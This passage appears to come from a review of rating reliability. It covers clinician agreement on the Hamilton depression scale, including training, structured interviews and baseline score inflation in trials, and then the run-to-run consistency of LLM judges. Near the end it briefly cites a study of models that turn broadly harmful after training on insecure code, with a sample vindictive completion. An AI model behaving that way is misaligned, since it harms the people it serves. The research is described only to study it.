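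None of the three letters shows that the weak items are reliable. A trial that compares average totals can tolerate considerable noise in retardation or insight, but a researcher who wants to know whether a drug relieves guilt has only the guilt item to go on. Bagby also argued that a subset of six items outperforms the full scale, and cited a study in which using a subset would have allowed trials to recruit a third fewer patients. But errors cancel out less across fewer items, so a shorter scale depends more on the reliability of each one.

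### Why two clinicians give different scores

*Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* (Kobak et al., 2009) examined why clinicians disagree, which the coefficients so far don't show. Two raters independently interviewed each of 30 depressed patients on the same day, and the researchers videotaped and transcribed every interview. The raters wrote down why they had given each score. Independent assessors then used the rationales, transcripts and tapes to code the main reason for each discrepancy.

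The researchers distinguished these sources of disagreement. The examples, which are invented, use the patient who feels guilty about letting her sister down.

| Source | What differs between the raters | Example | Share of discrepancies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretation variance | The significance they attach to what they observe | Both hear that the memory returns at night, but only one finds it troubling enough to count as rumination | 39% |
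| Information variance | What they learn, because they ask different questions | Only one asks about the nights | 30% |
| Criterion variance | The criteria they use to score the item | One reserves a score of 2 for constant rumination | 27% |
| Observation variance | What they notice and remember of the same information | The patient mentions the nights to both, and one forgets | 4% |

Kobak and colleagues also define subject variance, a real difference in the patient between the two interviews. The patient has little time to change when both interviews take place on the same day, but subject variance becomes important over longer gaps. In the studies that Trajković and colleagues collected, test-retest reliability ranged from 0.65 to 0.98 and generally fell as the interval between measurements grew.

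Interpretation variance and criterion variance are hard to separate. A scoring convention can fix disagreements that arise because raters apply different rules, but raters who accept the same rule may still interpret a patient's guilt differently and disagree about whether it meets that rule. The coding also relied partly on the raters' own explanations, which may have been tidier than the thinking behind the scores. The shares are therefore rough proportions, but they do show that few disagreements were due to observation, where one clinician had missed something the patient said.

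A third of the interviews were by raters who had never used the Hamilton scale, a third by experienced raters who had not been through calibration together, and a third by raters with both experience and calibration. The ICCs differed in a surprising order:

| Raters | ICC | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced and calibrated | 0.93 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| New to the scale | 0.77 | 0.27 to 0.94 |
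| Experienced but uncalibrated | 0.55 | −0.12 to 0.88 |

The intervals are a calculation from the published ICCs, with each treated as an ordinary correlation from 10 pairs of interviews. The method (Fisher's) has three steps:

1. Convert the coefficient to z = ½ ln((1 + ICC) / (1 − ICC)).
2. Add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), which is 0.74 when n is 10.
3. Convert both ends back to the original scale.

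All three intervals overlap. By the same approximation, the difference between the calibrated and uncalibrated experienced raters is borderline (p ≈ 0.05), and the difference between the uncalibrated experienced raters and the novices could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.45). As Kobak and colleagues observe, the uncalibrated experienced raters in their sample were less reliable than the novices, but ten pairs per group are far too few to conclude that experience makes raters worse.

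The two groups also interviewed different patients. If the uncalibrated raters' patients happened to be more alike, that alone would have lowered their ICC. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the spread of the patients' true scores would have to be about 3.3 times narrower to lower the ICC from 0.93 to 0.55 with no change in the raters' error.

The finding about criterion variance is stronger. Experienced and calibrated raters had significantly less of it than the other groups (P = 0.001), as one would expect if calibration works mainly by giving raters the same rules. One plausible explanation for the 0.55 is that each experienced clinician had developed their own conventions, while the novices had little to follow except the printed text, but the study is too small to test this.

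In other studies, more experienced raters agreed more closely with each other. Carrozzino and colleagues cite a study by O'Hara and Rehm in which experts reached an ICC of 0.91 and novices 0.76, close to the figures for Kobak's calibrated raters and beginners. The most experienced raters in the Dutch study also agreed best. These results are compatible with Kobak's if the experienced raters had trained or worked together, since they would then have had a shared standard as well as practice.

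### One recording or two interviews

Many reliability checks have raters score the same interview, so they can't measure information variance, the disagreement that arises when raters get different information from a patient. In Prasad and colleagues' study, a trained researcher in Bangalore interviewed 18 patients on video using a 21-item version of the scale, and a psychiatry resident later scored the recordings. The ICC was 0.989. Total scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points, so this corresponds to a typical error of less than 1 point.

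A recording also removes subject variance, because every rater sees the patient in the same condition. Raters can then disagree only about what to notice, how seriously to take it and which rule to apply. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that raters who interview a patient separately may differ more. They add that their interviewers knew about the reliability test, which may have changed how they asked questions.

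Kobak's shares allow a rough estimate of the difference. The estimate assumes that if information variance causes 30% of the discrepancies, a shared recording would remove 30% of the error variance. An ICC of 0.55 would then rise to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.7 × 0.45), or 0.64, while 0.77 would rise to 0.83 and 0.93 to 0.95. The real effect may be larger, because viewers can also tell from an interviewer's follow-up questions which symptoms the interviewer took seriously.

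Psychiatrists have also debated how to test the reliability of diagnoses. An article in Psychiatric News explains that the field trials for DSM-5, an edition of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, assessed patients afresh because having several raters review the same material is likely to inflate reliability. Repeated interviews do give lower figures for diagnoses. HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues of 46 studies, in which standardised interviews had a pooled test-retest kappa of 0.69. Making a yes/no diagnosis is a different task from scoring severity, so this figure doesn't transfer to the Hamilton total.

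Clinicians can also arrive at nearly the same total when they conduct separate interviews. Agreement on the total was 0.95 among the Vietnamese psychiatrists and 0.93 among Kobak's raters. Conditions favoured high agreement in both groups, because the Vietnamese study included a wide range of patients and Kobak's raters had been calibrated.

Scoring a recording is usually closer to what LLM judges do when they grade a fixed text. Conducting separate interviews is closer to what happens in a trial, where one clinician both gathers the evidence and scores it.

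### The trials that publish no figure

These coefficients come from the few researchers who measured agreement and published the result. Of the 5,548 articles that Trajković and colleagues collected, 409 (about 7%) gave any reliability coefficient, and that count includes internal consistency, which needs only one rater. Berendsen and colleagues found an interrater coefficient in 4.5% of 179 antidepressant trials. Another nine trials reported a reliability check but gave no number. Fifty trials (27.9%) mentioned training the raters, and some of these gave no further detail about the training.

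Berendsen and colleagues compare this with an earlier survey by Mulsant and colleagues, in which 19% of trials reported interrater reliability and 9% described training. They conclude that reporting of reliability has declined while reporting of training has improved. Some of the apparent decline could come from differences in the publications surveyed, since Mulsant's 63 trials came from two prestigious psychiatric journals between 1996 and 2000, and Berendsen's came from the medical literature at large.

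Some trials that reported no agreement coefficient may still have measured agreement. Berendsen and colleagues did not contact the trials' investigators, and they concede that some figures may have appeared in separate papers on trial design. They think this unlikely because researchers regard a reliability check as a strength and would mention it. That seems right when the result is good, but an investigator whose raters reached only 0.55 has an obvious reason to leave the number out.

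The pooled ICC of 0.937 probably overstates how well clinicians agree in trials generally, because teams that measure agreement are more likely to train their raters, and high coefficients are more likely to be published. The confidence interval of 0.914 to 0.954 doesn't account for either problem, since it reflects only the uncertainty among the published figures. Selective reporting could also have contributed to the improvement in agreement over time, along with better training and more structured interviews. The figures in the abstract aren't enough to separate these explanations.

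The reliability coefficient in a paper may not describe that paper's own ratings. *Avoidant Personality Traits and Avoidant Coping in Cognitive–Behavioral Therapy*, a new analysis of an existing psychotherapy trial, gives an ICC of 0.97 for the Hamilton scale and cites an earlier report as the source. Reusing the figure is reasonable, but if several papers do so, they are all reporting the same reliability check.

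### What the difference means for a patient

If a trial requires a Hamilton total of at least 20, rating error can exclude a patient whose true score is 22. If totals in the clinic have a standard deviation of 6, an ICC of 0.93 means a typical error of about 1.6 points, and the clinician will wrongly turn this patient away about 6% of the time. With an ICC of 0.55, the typical error is about 4 points, and the chance of a wrong rejection is about 27%.

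Experienced, calibrated clinicians score the Hamilton total consistently. The criticism that clinicians are inconsistent is better supported for individual items, particularly those scored from behaviour in the interview, and perhaps for clinicians who have never compared their scoring with anyone else's. For most antidepressant trials, readers cannot tell whether agreement between raters was closer to 0.93 or to 0.55.

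## Which anchors and training methods make clinicians agree

Two clinicians who score a patient differently may have asked different questions, applied different rules, or heard the same answer and judged it differently. Researchers have tried to fix these problems with set questions, better anchors, practice on recorded interviews, and second raters who check scores while a trial is running. Each method addresses only some of the causes. Set questions, for example, don't help when both clinicians hear a patient describe bad nights but disagree about whether they amount to rumination.

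### Set questions

Hamilton left the questions to the interviewer. In 1988, Janet Williams published a standard set, the Structured Interview Guide for the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale (SIGH-D). For each item, the clinician asks the standard question, follows up until the answer is clear enough to score, and picks a score from the anchors. The guide mainly reduces information variance (differences in what clinicians learn). Some variance of this kind remains because clinicians still choose many of their follow-up questions.

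According to Carrozzino and colleagues, 18 of the SIGH-D's 21 items had better test-retest reliability in Williams's study than in an earlier study of an unstructured version. The exceptions were late insomnia, retardation and agitation. Clinicians score retardation and agitation by eye, so better questions shouldn't help much with those two. This is some evidence that the questions caused the improvement on the other items, although the two studies had different patients and raters. Potts and colleagues, who wrote another structured version, also had trouble with retardation and agitation, as well as with insight and weight loss. Their inexperienced raters reached an ICC of 0.92 on the total score.

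In a more direct test, Moberg and colleagues found significantly higher interrater reliability with a structured version of the Hamilton scale than with an unstructured 24-item version.

It is harder to tell whether the set questions or the anchors contribute more to agreement. In the studies that Carrozzino and colleagues collected, coefficients ranged from 0.81 to 0.98 for versions with anchors but no set questions, and from 0.84 to 0.98 for versions with both. These ranges are nearly the same, but they come from different patients, raters and types of coefficient, so comparing them can't show which contributes more.

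### Separate ratings for intensity and frequency

Many symptoms vary in both severity and frequency, and a clinician with a single list of anchors has to weigh the two informally, for example when deciding whether mild guilt all day is worse than severe guilt once a week. An international team began work in 2000 on a new version of the scale, the GRID-HAMD, to standardise this judgement. For most items, the clinician rates intensity down the side of a chart and frequency along the top, and finds the score where the two meet (Henrique-Araújo, Osório and colleagues, 2014). The team also rewrote several troublesome anchors, added scoring conventions for every item, and based the interview guide on the SIGH-D.

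Here is an invented grid for guilt in the same style:

| Intensity | Occasionally | Much of the time | Nearly all the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild: self-reproach that the patient can put aside | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Moderate: rumination that is hard to put aside | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Severe: belief that the illness is a punishment | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Suppose the patient who let her sister down says she thinks about it two nights a week. Both clinicians choose "occasionally". One calls the guilt mild because she gets back to sleep, and the other calls it moderate because she first lies awake for an hour. Both give her a 1. If she had these thoughts much of the time, the same disagreement would produce a 1 and a 2, but the clinicians could see at once that they disagreed about intensity, and their team could write a convention for rating it. The grid therefore addresses criterion variance (different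 rules) and part of interpretation variance (different judgements of the same answer).

Williams and colleagues tested the new version of the scale in *The GRID-HAMD* (2008). Across 30 pairs of interviews, its interrater reliability was better than that of the Guy version, an older form without set questions, and as good as that of the SIGH-D. Carrozzino and colleagues report intraclass correlations of 0.95 for the GRID-HAMD and 0.78 for the Guy version (p = 0.001). If patients' total scores have a standard deviation of 6, a clinician's typical error is about 1.3 points with the GRID-HAMD and 2.8 with the Guy version.

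The grid version was more reliable than the Guy version and about as reliable as the SIGH-D. The SIGH-D also has set questions and anchors but no grid, so the grid itself added no measurable reliability, though a small benefit could easily go undetected with thirty pairs. The grid may also help in ways that an ICC doesn't measure, such as showing a team where its disagreements come from.

Better agreement doesn't fix a badly designed item. In their 2004 review, *The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale*, Bagby and his colleagues welcomed the GRID-HAMD's prompts and scoring guidelines but objected that its developers had kept the original 17 items, most of which still measure more than one thing. For example, the item for general bodily symptoms covers both tiredness and aching muscles. A scoring convention can get every clinician to combine the two in the same way, but nobody can tell from the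 score whether the patient is tired or in pain.

### Why training can add little

Two groups of researchers then tested whether clinicians need training to use the GRID-HAMD. In *The new GRID Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression demonstrates excellent inter-rater reliability*, Tabuse, Kalali and colleagues (2007) had 70 Japanese clinicians score videotaped interviews before and after a training program. Agreement on the total score was excellent even before the training, among both experienced and inexperienced clinicians.

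In Brazil, Henrique-Araújo and colleagues ran a harder test with 85 professionals, most of whom were psychologists and 73% of whom had never used the Hamilton scale. Their videos showed real patients, who can be camera-shy or give ambivalent answers, whereas the Japanese videos used actors. The researchers randomly assigned raters to score either videos 1 and 2 before an eight-hour course and videos 3 and 4 after it, or videos 3 and 4 before and 1 and 2 after. This let them compare raters who had taken the course with those who had not on every video, which makes the study close to a randomised experiment.

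The ICCs for the 17-item total ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, and the course made no significant difference on any of the four videos. When the researchers split the raters by background, a few less experienced groups agreed better after the course, in three comparisons for one video and one for another. They made many such comparisons, so some of these gains may be due to chance.

(An ICC normally requires several patients, and each video showed only one. The "cases" were presumably the items of the scale, with the coefficient measuring whether raters agreed on which symptoms were worse. These figures shouldn't be compared with ICCs calculated across patients.)

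Training adds least when the written materials have already made the rules clear. The Brazilian raters had 30 minutes to read the items, instructions and guidelines before they scored their first video, so the "before training" group had already learned the conventions. After that, the course could mainly improve their interpretation.

Agreement also has less room to improve when it starts high. In *Sources of unreliability in depression ratings*, criterion variance caused 27% of the discrepancies. Suppose a course removed all criterion variance, and error variance fell by 27% as a result. Raters who started with an ICC of 0.55 would reach 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.73 × 0.45), or 0.63. Raters who started at 0.90 would reach only 0.92, a change that would be hard to detect in a study with four videos.

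### Practice with expert scores

Kølbæk, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Accuracy and Reliability of Ratings on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale*, tested training on people who had not just read a manual. They recruited 110 staff of Danish psychiatric services, more than half of them nurses, and put them through a three-day program:

1. The participants watched a recorded interview with a real patient and scored it without any instruction. Their form had anchors.
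2. They watched an hour-long video about the symptoms, the scoring conventions and the principles of interviewing.
3. They scored five more recorded interviews. After each one, they watched a video that gave the reference score for every item and the reasons for it.

Eight trained raters produced the reference scores by rating each interview separately and then discussing every item until they agreed. The researchers counted a participant as accurate on an interview if every item was within 1 point of its reference score and the total was within 6 points of the reference total.

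The share of participants who were accurate rose from 43% on the first interview to 70% on the last (p < 0.001). These figures understate accuracy on individual items, because being off by more than 1 point on any one of the 17 items is enough to fail. If errors on different items were independent, a 43% pass rate would mean that participants were within 1 point on about 95% of items (0.95 to the 17th power is roughly 0.43), and a 70% pass rate would mean about 98%. But the standard is very lenient for the eight items scored from 0 to 2, since a participant who always answers 1 can never fail them. Kølbæk and colleagues concede that their criterion may be too permissive for these items.

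Agreement among the participants improved as well, though at different points in the program for different items. These are some of the AC1 values:

| Item | First interview, no instruction | Second interview, after the conventions video | Sixth interview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual interest | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| General bodily symptoms | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Retardation | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
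| Early insomnia | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Guilt | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Agitation | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Total | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Nearly all of the gain on sexual interest came before participants saw any reference scores, so they seem to have needed the rules for that item more than practice. Kølbæk and colleagues suggest that clinicians often skip the subject in training to spare the patient's feelings, which would leave them with little idea how to score it. Retardation improved more gradually, which makes sense because clinicians score it by eye, and it is hard to know what moderate slowness looks like before seeing several slowed patients.

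The conventions video didn't help at first with general bodily symptoms. Raters have to count tiredness and muscle aches unless they clearly come from something else, such as an infection or a football match the day before. Raters may need several examples before they all apply that exclusion the same way.

Much of the apparent contradiction between the Danish and Brazilian results may come from when the raters learned the conventions. The Brazilian raters read them before the first measurement, while the Danish raters saw them after it. Both results are consistent with the idea that learning the conventions produces a large part of the improvement.

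The Danish study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from scoring six interviews in a row. Different groups saw the interviews in different orders, which spread the difficult patients across the sessions but didn't balance them perfectly. Accuracy rose to 65% on the third interview, fell to 57% on the fourth and recovered to 69% on the fifth. Among the 25 psychologists and doctors, it rose from 52% on the fifth interview to 83% on the sixth, too big a jump to come from learning alone. The final 70% is therefore a rough figure. Among staff such as physiotherapists and health care workers, accuracy was still only 48% at the end. Nobody tested the participants again months later, so it is unclear how long the improvement lasted. The region has since made the program compulsory for new staff who treat depression.

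Experience was a poor substitute for training in this study. Participants who had done more than ten Hamilton ratings were no more likely to be accurate on the first interview than those who had done none. The estimate for long clinical experience was much less certain. People with more than five years' experience had 2.18 times the odds of being accurate compared with people who had a year or less, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 5.55, so long experience might make no difference or a large one.

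Steven Targum examined the same question in a larger study, *Evaluating rater competency for CNS clinical trials* (2006). At nine meetings for investigators in central nervous system (CNS) trials, 1,241 raters scored videotaped interviews on the Hamilton scale and two other scales. Among the 485 attending their first training session, clinical experience did not significantly predict accuracy on the Hamilton scale, though it came close (P = 0.06). Raters who had attended more sessions did better (P < 0.001). Among raters with at least five years of clinical experience, those who had attended five or more sessions also outperformed the first-timers.

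In Targum's comparison, the raters or their employers chose how many sessions they attended. Raters who had been to five sessions had probably worked on several trials, and trial organisers may have stopped inviting those who rated badly. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence that repeated sessions caused the improvement, though it is good evidence that years in a clinic don't guarantee accurate scoring.

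Scoring videos also doesn't test whether clinicians can interview, since someone else has already asked the questions. According to *Development of a standardized training program for the Hamilton Depression Scale* (2003), trials usually teach the scale at a start-up meeting, with too little time and little chance to see whether trainees can conduct an interview. One solution is to certify raters in both interviewing and scoring. In *A new approach to rater training and certification in a multicenter clinical trial*, Kobak, Lipsitz and colleagues required 46 raters to complete an online tutorial and then live, applied training before rating patients.

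Researchers can judge interviewing separately from scoring. In *Rating the raters*, an expert listened to 104 taped Hamilton interviews from two drug trials and assessed, among other things, whether the interviewer kept to the guide, followed up on the patient's answers and stayed neutral. A clinician could match every reference score on a training video and still do badly on this assessment.

### Checks while the trial is running

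A clinician who scores accurately at the start of a trial may score differently a year later. This is called rater drift, and initial training can't detect it. *EFFORT-D*, a trial of running therapy for depression, had its three assessors rate a patient from outside the trial every month, and scheduled more training if two assessors' Hamilton totals differed by more than 2 points. This limit is strict, since two raters who each had a typical error of 1.5 points would exceed it about a quarter of the time without any drift.

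Rohan, Evans and colleagues (2013), in *Cognitive-behavioral therapy vs. light therapy for preventing winter depression recurrence*, planned a more elaborate check for a trial in Vermont. They used a 29-item scale that combines the 21-item Hamilton scale with 8 items for symptoms typical of winter depression. Trainees first discussed every item in a group, practised on at least three tapes, observed an experienced rater at work, and interviewed the lead researcher, who played a patient. During the trial, the check went as follows:

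1. One rater interviewed the patient, and a second scored the recording. Neither knew which treatment the patient had received.
2. The statistician picked out interviews on which their totals differed by 5 points or more.
3. Two new raters scored each of these recordings.
4. The statistician looked for items on which the original rater disagreed with at least two of the other three.
5. The two new raters discussed those items and agreed on a score. If they couldn't, the lead researcher decided, without knowing who the patient was.

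If the original rater gives a patient 3 for depressed mood and the other three all give 2, the new raters reconsider that item. If the original rater gives 1 for guilt and the others give 1, 1 and 2, the original score stands.

*A protocol for the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression* (2016) reports ICCs from 0.923 to 0.967 across 1,535 recorded interviews with 177 patients. Only 86 interviews (5.6%) had a discrepancy large enough for review. By then the team was also reviewing interviews on which the two raters disagreed about whether the patient's depression had returned.

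The consensus procedure doesn't explain those ICCs, because Rohan and colleagues calculated reliability from the scores before correction. The high agreement reflects the interview guide, the scoring rules and the training. The procedure gave the 86 worst disagreements a second look, which probably made the trial's final scores more accurate, although there was no outside standard to check them against. It couldn't catch a mistake that both raters made, or a question that the interviewer never asked. The statistician also left out retardation and agitation, the two Hamilton items that require seeing the patient, where agreement is often worst.

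Trials that use the MADRS, which has ten items scored from 0 to 6, have run a similar system with far more interviews. *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* (Targum and Catania, 2019) analysed 3,736 interviews from five trials. Raters at the trial sites conducted and scored the interviews, and remote raters scored the recordings without knowing the site's score or which visit it was. The typical errors below are calculated from the published ICCs and standard deviations.

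| Visit | Standard deviation of site scores | ICC | Typical error in points | Average site score minus remote score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screening | 5.0 | 0.75 | 2.5 | +0.96 |
| Baseline | 6.1 | 0.83 | 2.5 | +0.22 |
| During treatment | 11.2 | 0.95 | 2.5 | +0.17 |
| End of trial | 12.1 | 0.97 | 2.2 | −0.20 |

The raters' typical error hardly changed as the trials went on. The ICC rose mainly because the patients' scores became more varied.

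When a site rater's scores were often far from the remote scores, a reviewer telephoned the rater to discuss them. The usual causes were ignored conventions and interviews that were too short. Agreement improved afterwards in almost every case, and three raters who didn't improve had to leave their trials. Some of this improvement would have happened without the call, because when raters are singled out for large discrepancies, those discrepancies are usually partly due to chance and tend to shrink in later ratings.

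Checking a clinician's scores for consistency costs less than adding a second rater. In *Consistency checks to improve measurement with the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression*, Rabinowitz, Williams and colleagues propose logical and statistical checks on a patient's scores, both between items and between visits. For example, a computer could flag a patient who scores 0 for depressed mood and 4 for suicide. This combination is possible but worth asking the clinician about. Such checks would miss a clinician whose scores are consistently 3 points too high.

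### The incentive to score high at entry

Clinicians at trial sites often have a reason to score patients too high. Sponsors commonly pay a site for each patient it enrols, and a clinician may also want a patient to get a place. If the trial requires a Hamilton total of 20 and the patient seems to be at 17, the clinician can add the missing 3 points by scoring a few borderline items generously, without necessarily feeling dishonest about any of them.

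Once the patient is in the trial, raters no longer have an incentive to inflate the score. If the baseline was inflated to 20 and the next rating is an honest 17, the patient seems to have improved by 3 points, whether on the drug or on placebo. This baseline inflation raises the apparent placebo response, admits patients who are less ill than their scores suggest, and can hide a drug's real effect. Interrater reliability may not reveal it, because two raters at the same site with the same incentive can inflate scores by the same amount and agree perfectly.

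*Comparing Baseline MADRS Distributions by Inclusionary Scale Use in Major Depression Studies* (Kott, zu Eulenburg and colleagues, 2026) looked for inflation in 7,034 baseline MADRS scores from 20 trials. Fourteen trials used the MADRS to decide who could enter, and the other six used the Hamilton scale. After adjustment for how strict each trial's threshold was, MADRS scores were 2.6 points higher in the trials that used the MADRS for entry (p < 0.001).

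Sapko, Kolesar and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assurance of Depression Ratings in Psychiatric Clinical Trials*, compared pairs of raters within a single trial. They worked for or with NRx Pharmaceuticals, which was testing its drug in patients with bipolar depression and suicidal thoughts. Three expert raters employed by the company listened to recordings of MADRS interviews within 48 hours and scored them without seeing the site rater's score. If the totals differed by 4 points or more, the expert discussed the interview with the site rater. Of the 236 pairs, 94.5% were within 3 points of each other. This share was lowest at baseline (87.9%) and rose to 100% at the final visit, as one would expect if the discussions improved agreement.

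At baseline, the site rater gave the higher score in 39 of the 58 pairs and the lower score in 13, which fits inflation. But site raters also scored higher more often than lower at every later visit (94 pairs against 51 in total), when patients no longer had to meet an entry threshold. Excluding ties, site raters were higher in 75% of baseline pairs and 65% of later ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18, treating the pairs as independent). Site raters may have scored higher partly because they could see the patient's face, while the company's experts had only the audio.

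Perfectly honest raters would also produce some excess at entry. Take four patients, two with a true score of 19 and two with a true score of 21, and a clinician who scores one of each pair 2 points too high and the other 2 points too low:

| True score | Error | Recorded score | Enters a trial that requires 20? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 | +2 | 21 | Yes |
| 19 | −2 | 17 | No |
| 21 | +2 | 23 | Yes |
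| 21 | −2 | 19 | No |

The clinician's errors average zero, but the patients who enter have scores that are 2 points too high because the threshold selects for upward errors. Kott and colleagues' 2.6 points probably include some of this effect, because a trial that selects patients on the MADRS also selects for upward errors on the MADRS, and adjusting for the height of the threshold doesn't remove them. The excess of nearly 1 point at screening in Targum and Catania's data could have the same cause.

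Deliberate or half-deliberate inflation is still likely, given the incentive, but these studies don't show how much of the excess it causes. Some remedies work whether the excess comes from inflation or from selecting patients whose scores were too high by error. Kott and colleagues recommend using one scale to select patients and another to measure the outcome, or having independent raters away from the site do the ratings. A trial can also remove most of the selected errors by measuring the baseline again after a patient has qualified, as long as the second score doesn't affect entry.

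### Which methods have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for using set questions and anchors together. Williams et al. and Moberg et al. each compared structured and unstructured versions directly and found a significant difference in favour of structure. The SIGH-D did not improve agreement on the two items that clinicians score by observation. This also supports the case for set questions, which would not be expected to help with those items.

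Practice with expert scores comes second. The Danish raters improved a lot, but there was no control group, and Targum didn't assign raters to their training. In the Brazilian study, the best-designed test of a course, the course added little for raters who had already read the conventions. Practice probably helps most with items that are hard to learn from a written description, such as retardation, and with staff who have no manual or haven't read it.

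Continuing checks have the weakest evidence for improving agreement between raters. Agreement was excellent in Rohan's and Sapko's trials, but their raters were also experienced or carefully trained, and neither trial had a comparison group without the checks. The checks are mainly useful for finding problems that develop after training, including drift and inflated entry scores. There is no evidence yet that the grid itself, apart from the questions and conventions that come with it, improves reliability over the SIGH-D.

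A trial team with little money should therefore start with a structured interview guide and written conventions, and make sure its raters have read them. It could spend what is left on having people outside the team score some of the recordings, particularly those used to decide who enters the trial.

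## How consistently LLM judges grade

An LLM judge usually grades a fixed text, so it avoids the disagreements that arise when clinicians ask different questions. But it can give the same text different scores when it grades it twice. Published figures for a single judge's consistency across repeated gradings range from 0.27 to 0.99. Agreement between different judges tends to be lower. Even a judge that repeats its verdicts almost perfectly can change them when the order of two answers is swapped.

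### Why the same prompt can get two scores

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If p is a token's original probability and T is the temperature, then

new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

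Suppose a judge grading the answer about the wool rug gives a 60% probability to a score of 3 and 40% to a score of 4.

| Temperature | Probability of a 3 | Chance that two runs agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.6 | 66% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 67% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the judge always gives a score of 3. The model still assigns the same probabilities to the other scores, but repeated runs no longer reveal them. Scores can vary more when the judge writes out its reasoning first, because a different word early on can lead to a different score.

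Some variation remains even at temperature 0. Servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it adds, a different order can change the last digits of the result, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. The model itself may also change over longer periods. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, caution that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice, which would be an LLM judge's version of rater drift.

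### From 0.27 to 0.98

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three judges three times each at temperature 0.6, with the same prompts every time. On one test set, MT-Bench, the judge reads two chatbots' answers to a question and a follow-up, then picks the better chatbot or calls a tie. On another, SummaC, it decides whether a summary is consistent with the article. These are the alphas between each judge's own runs:

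| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | SummaC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 0.265 | 0.326 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | January 2025 | 0.507 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 0.563 | 0.788 |

Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. On the other 38.7%, at most one of the three pairs of runs agreed, so the average agreement between two runs was at most 61.3% + 38.7%/3, or about 74%.

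Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, got a very different result. They studied models that become generally harmful after training on insecure computer code, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) to score the models' sentence completions from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned. To check the judge's consistency, they had it score 100 completions three times each at temperature 0. The ICC was 0.977, and 94 of the 100 completions got the same score every time. The researchers had chosen about equal numbers of low-, middle- and high-scoring completions, and such a wide range raises the ICC.

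The settings seem to explain most of the gap between the two studies. Norman and colleagues ran 17 judges repeatedly on MT-Bench at temperature 0 and got alphas between 0.888 and 0.992. Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) reached 0.954, compared with 0.265 for Llama 3.1 at temperature 0.6. The two models are the same size and came out five months apart, so the newer version is unlikely to account for much of the difference. Qwen 3 8B (April 2025) reached 0.992, while a larger Qwen model scored 0.563 in the earlier study. Besides using a lower temperature, Norman and colleagues used a different prompt and switched off or limited the reasoning that some models do before they answer.

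Consistency also varies by model. At temperature 0.6, Qwen3's alpha was twice Llama's on identical comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems fairly insensitive to temperature, at least over a small range. When Schreiber and Goldstein raised the temperature to 0.3, its scores changed by an average of only 0.21 points on the 10-point scale.

The task has a smaller but noticeable effect. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Haiku's alpha was 0.935 on MT-Bench and 0.906 on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's analysis, people's agreement with one another on MT-Bench had an alpha of only 0.478. A judge that doesn't always choose the same answer isn't necessarily a bad judge if people also disagree about which answer is better.

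A single model can look reliable on one criterion and unreliable on another. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) grade transcripts of AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks such as searching the web or editing code. Over five runs on research tasks, the judge's alpha was 0.934 for how efficiently the agent worked and 0.628 for the quality of its plan. On coding tasks, the alpha for efficiency was 0.618, although the judge's efficiency scores varied slightly less from run to run than on research tasks (the average standard deviations were 0.041 and 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1). Alpha was probably lower because the coding agent was about equally efficient in every transcript, which is the same narrow-range problem that lowers a clinician's ICC.

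Setting the temperature to 0 is an easy way to get a high figure, and it may not cost much accuracy. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling makes judges worse. Their figures for SummaC, which average the accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries, are weak support for that:

| Judge | One run, on average | Without sampling | Majority of three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
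| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

The losses from turning off sampling are no bigger than the ordinary variation between runs. The gains from majority voting are larger, and they appeared for all three judges. A developer who can run a judge three times therefore has some reason to leave sampling on and use the majority vote.

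### Two judges with different habits

As a harder test, Schreiber and Goldstein had a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025), score the same 100 completions with the same prompt. Its alpha with Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.627, and the two judges' scores for the same completion differed by an average of 2.27 points.

The judges used the scale differently. GPT-4.1-mini gave 81% of the completions either a 0 or a 10, while Haiku did so for 39%. Suppose a model completes "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "make sure everybody heard about it". One judge might give this mildly vindictive completion a 4 and the other a 0, even if both mark it down for the same reason.

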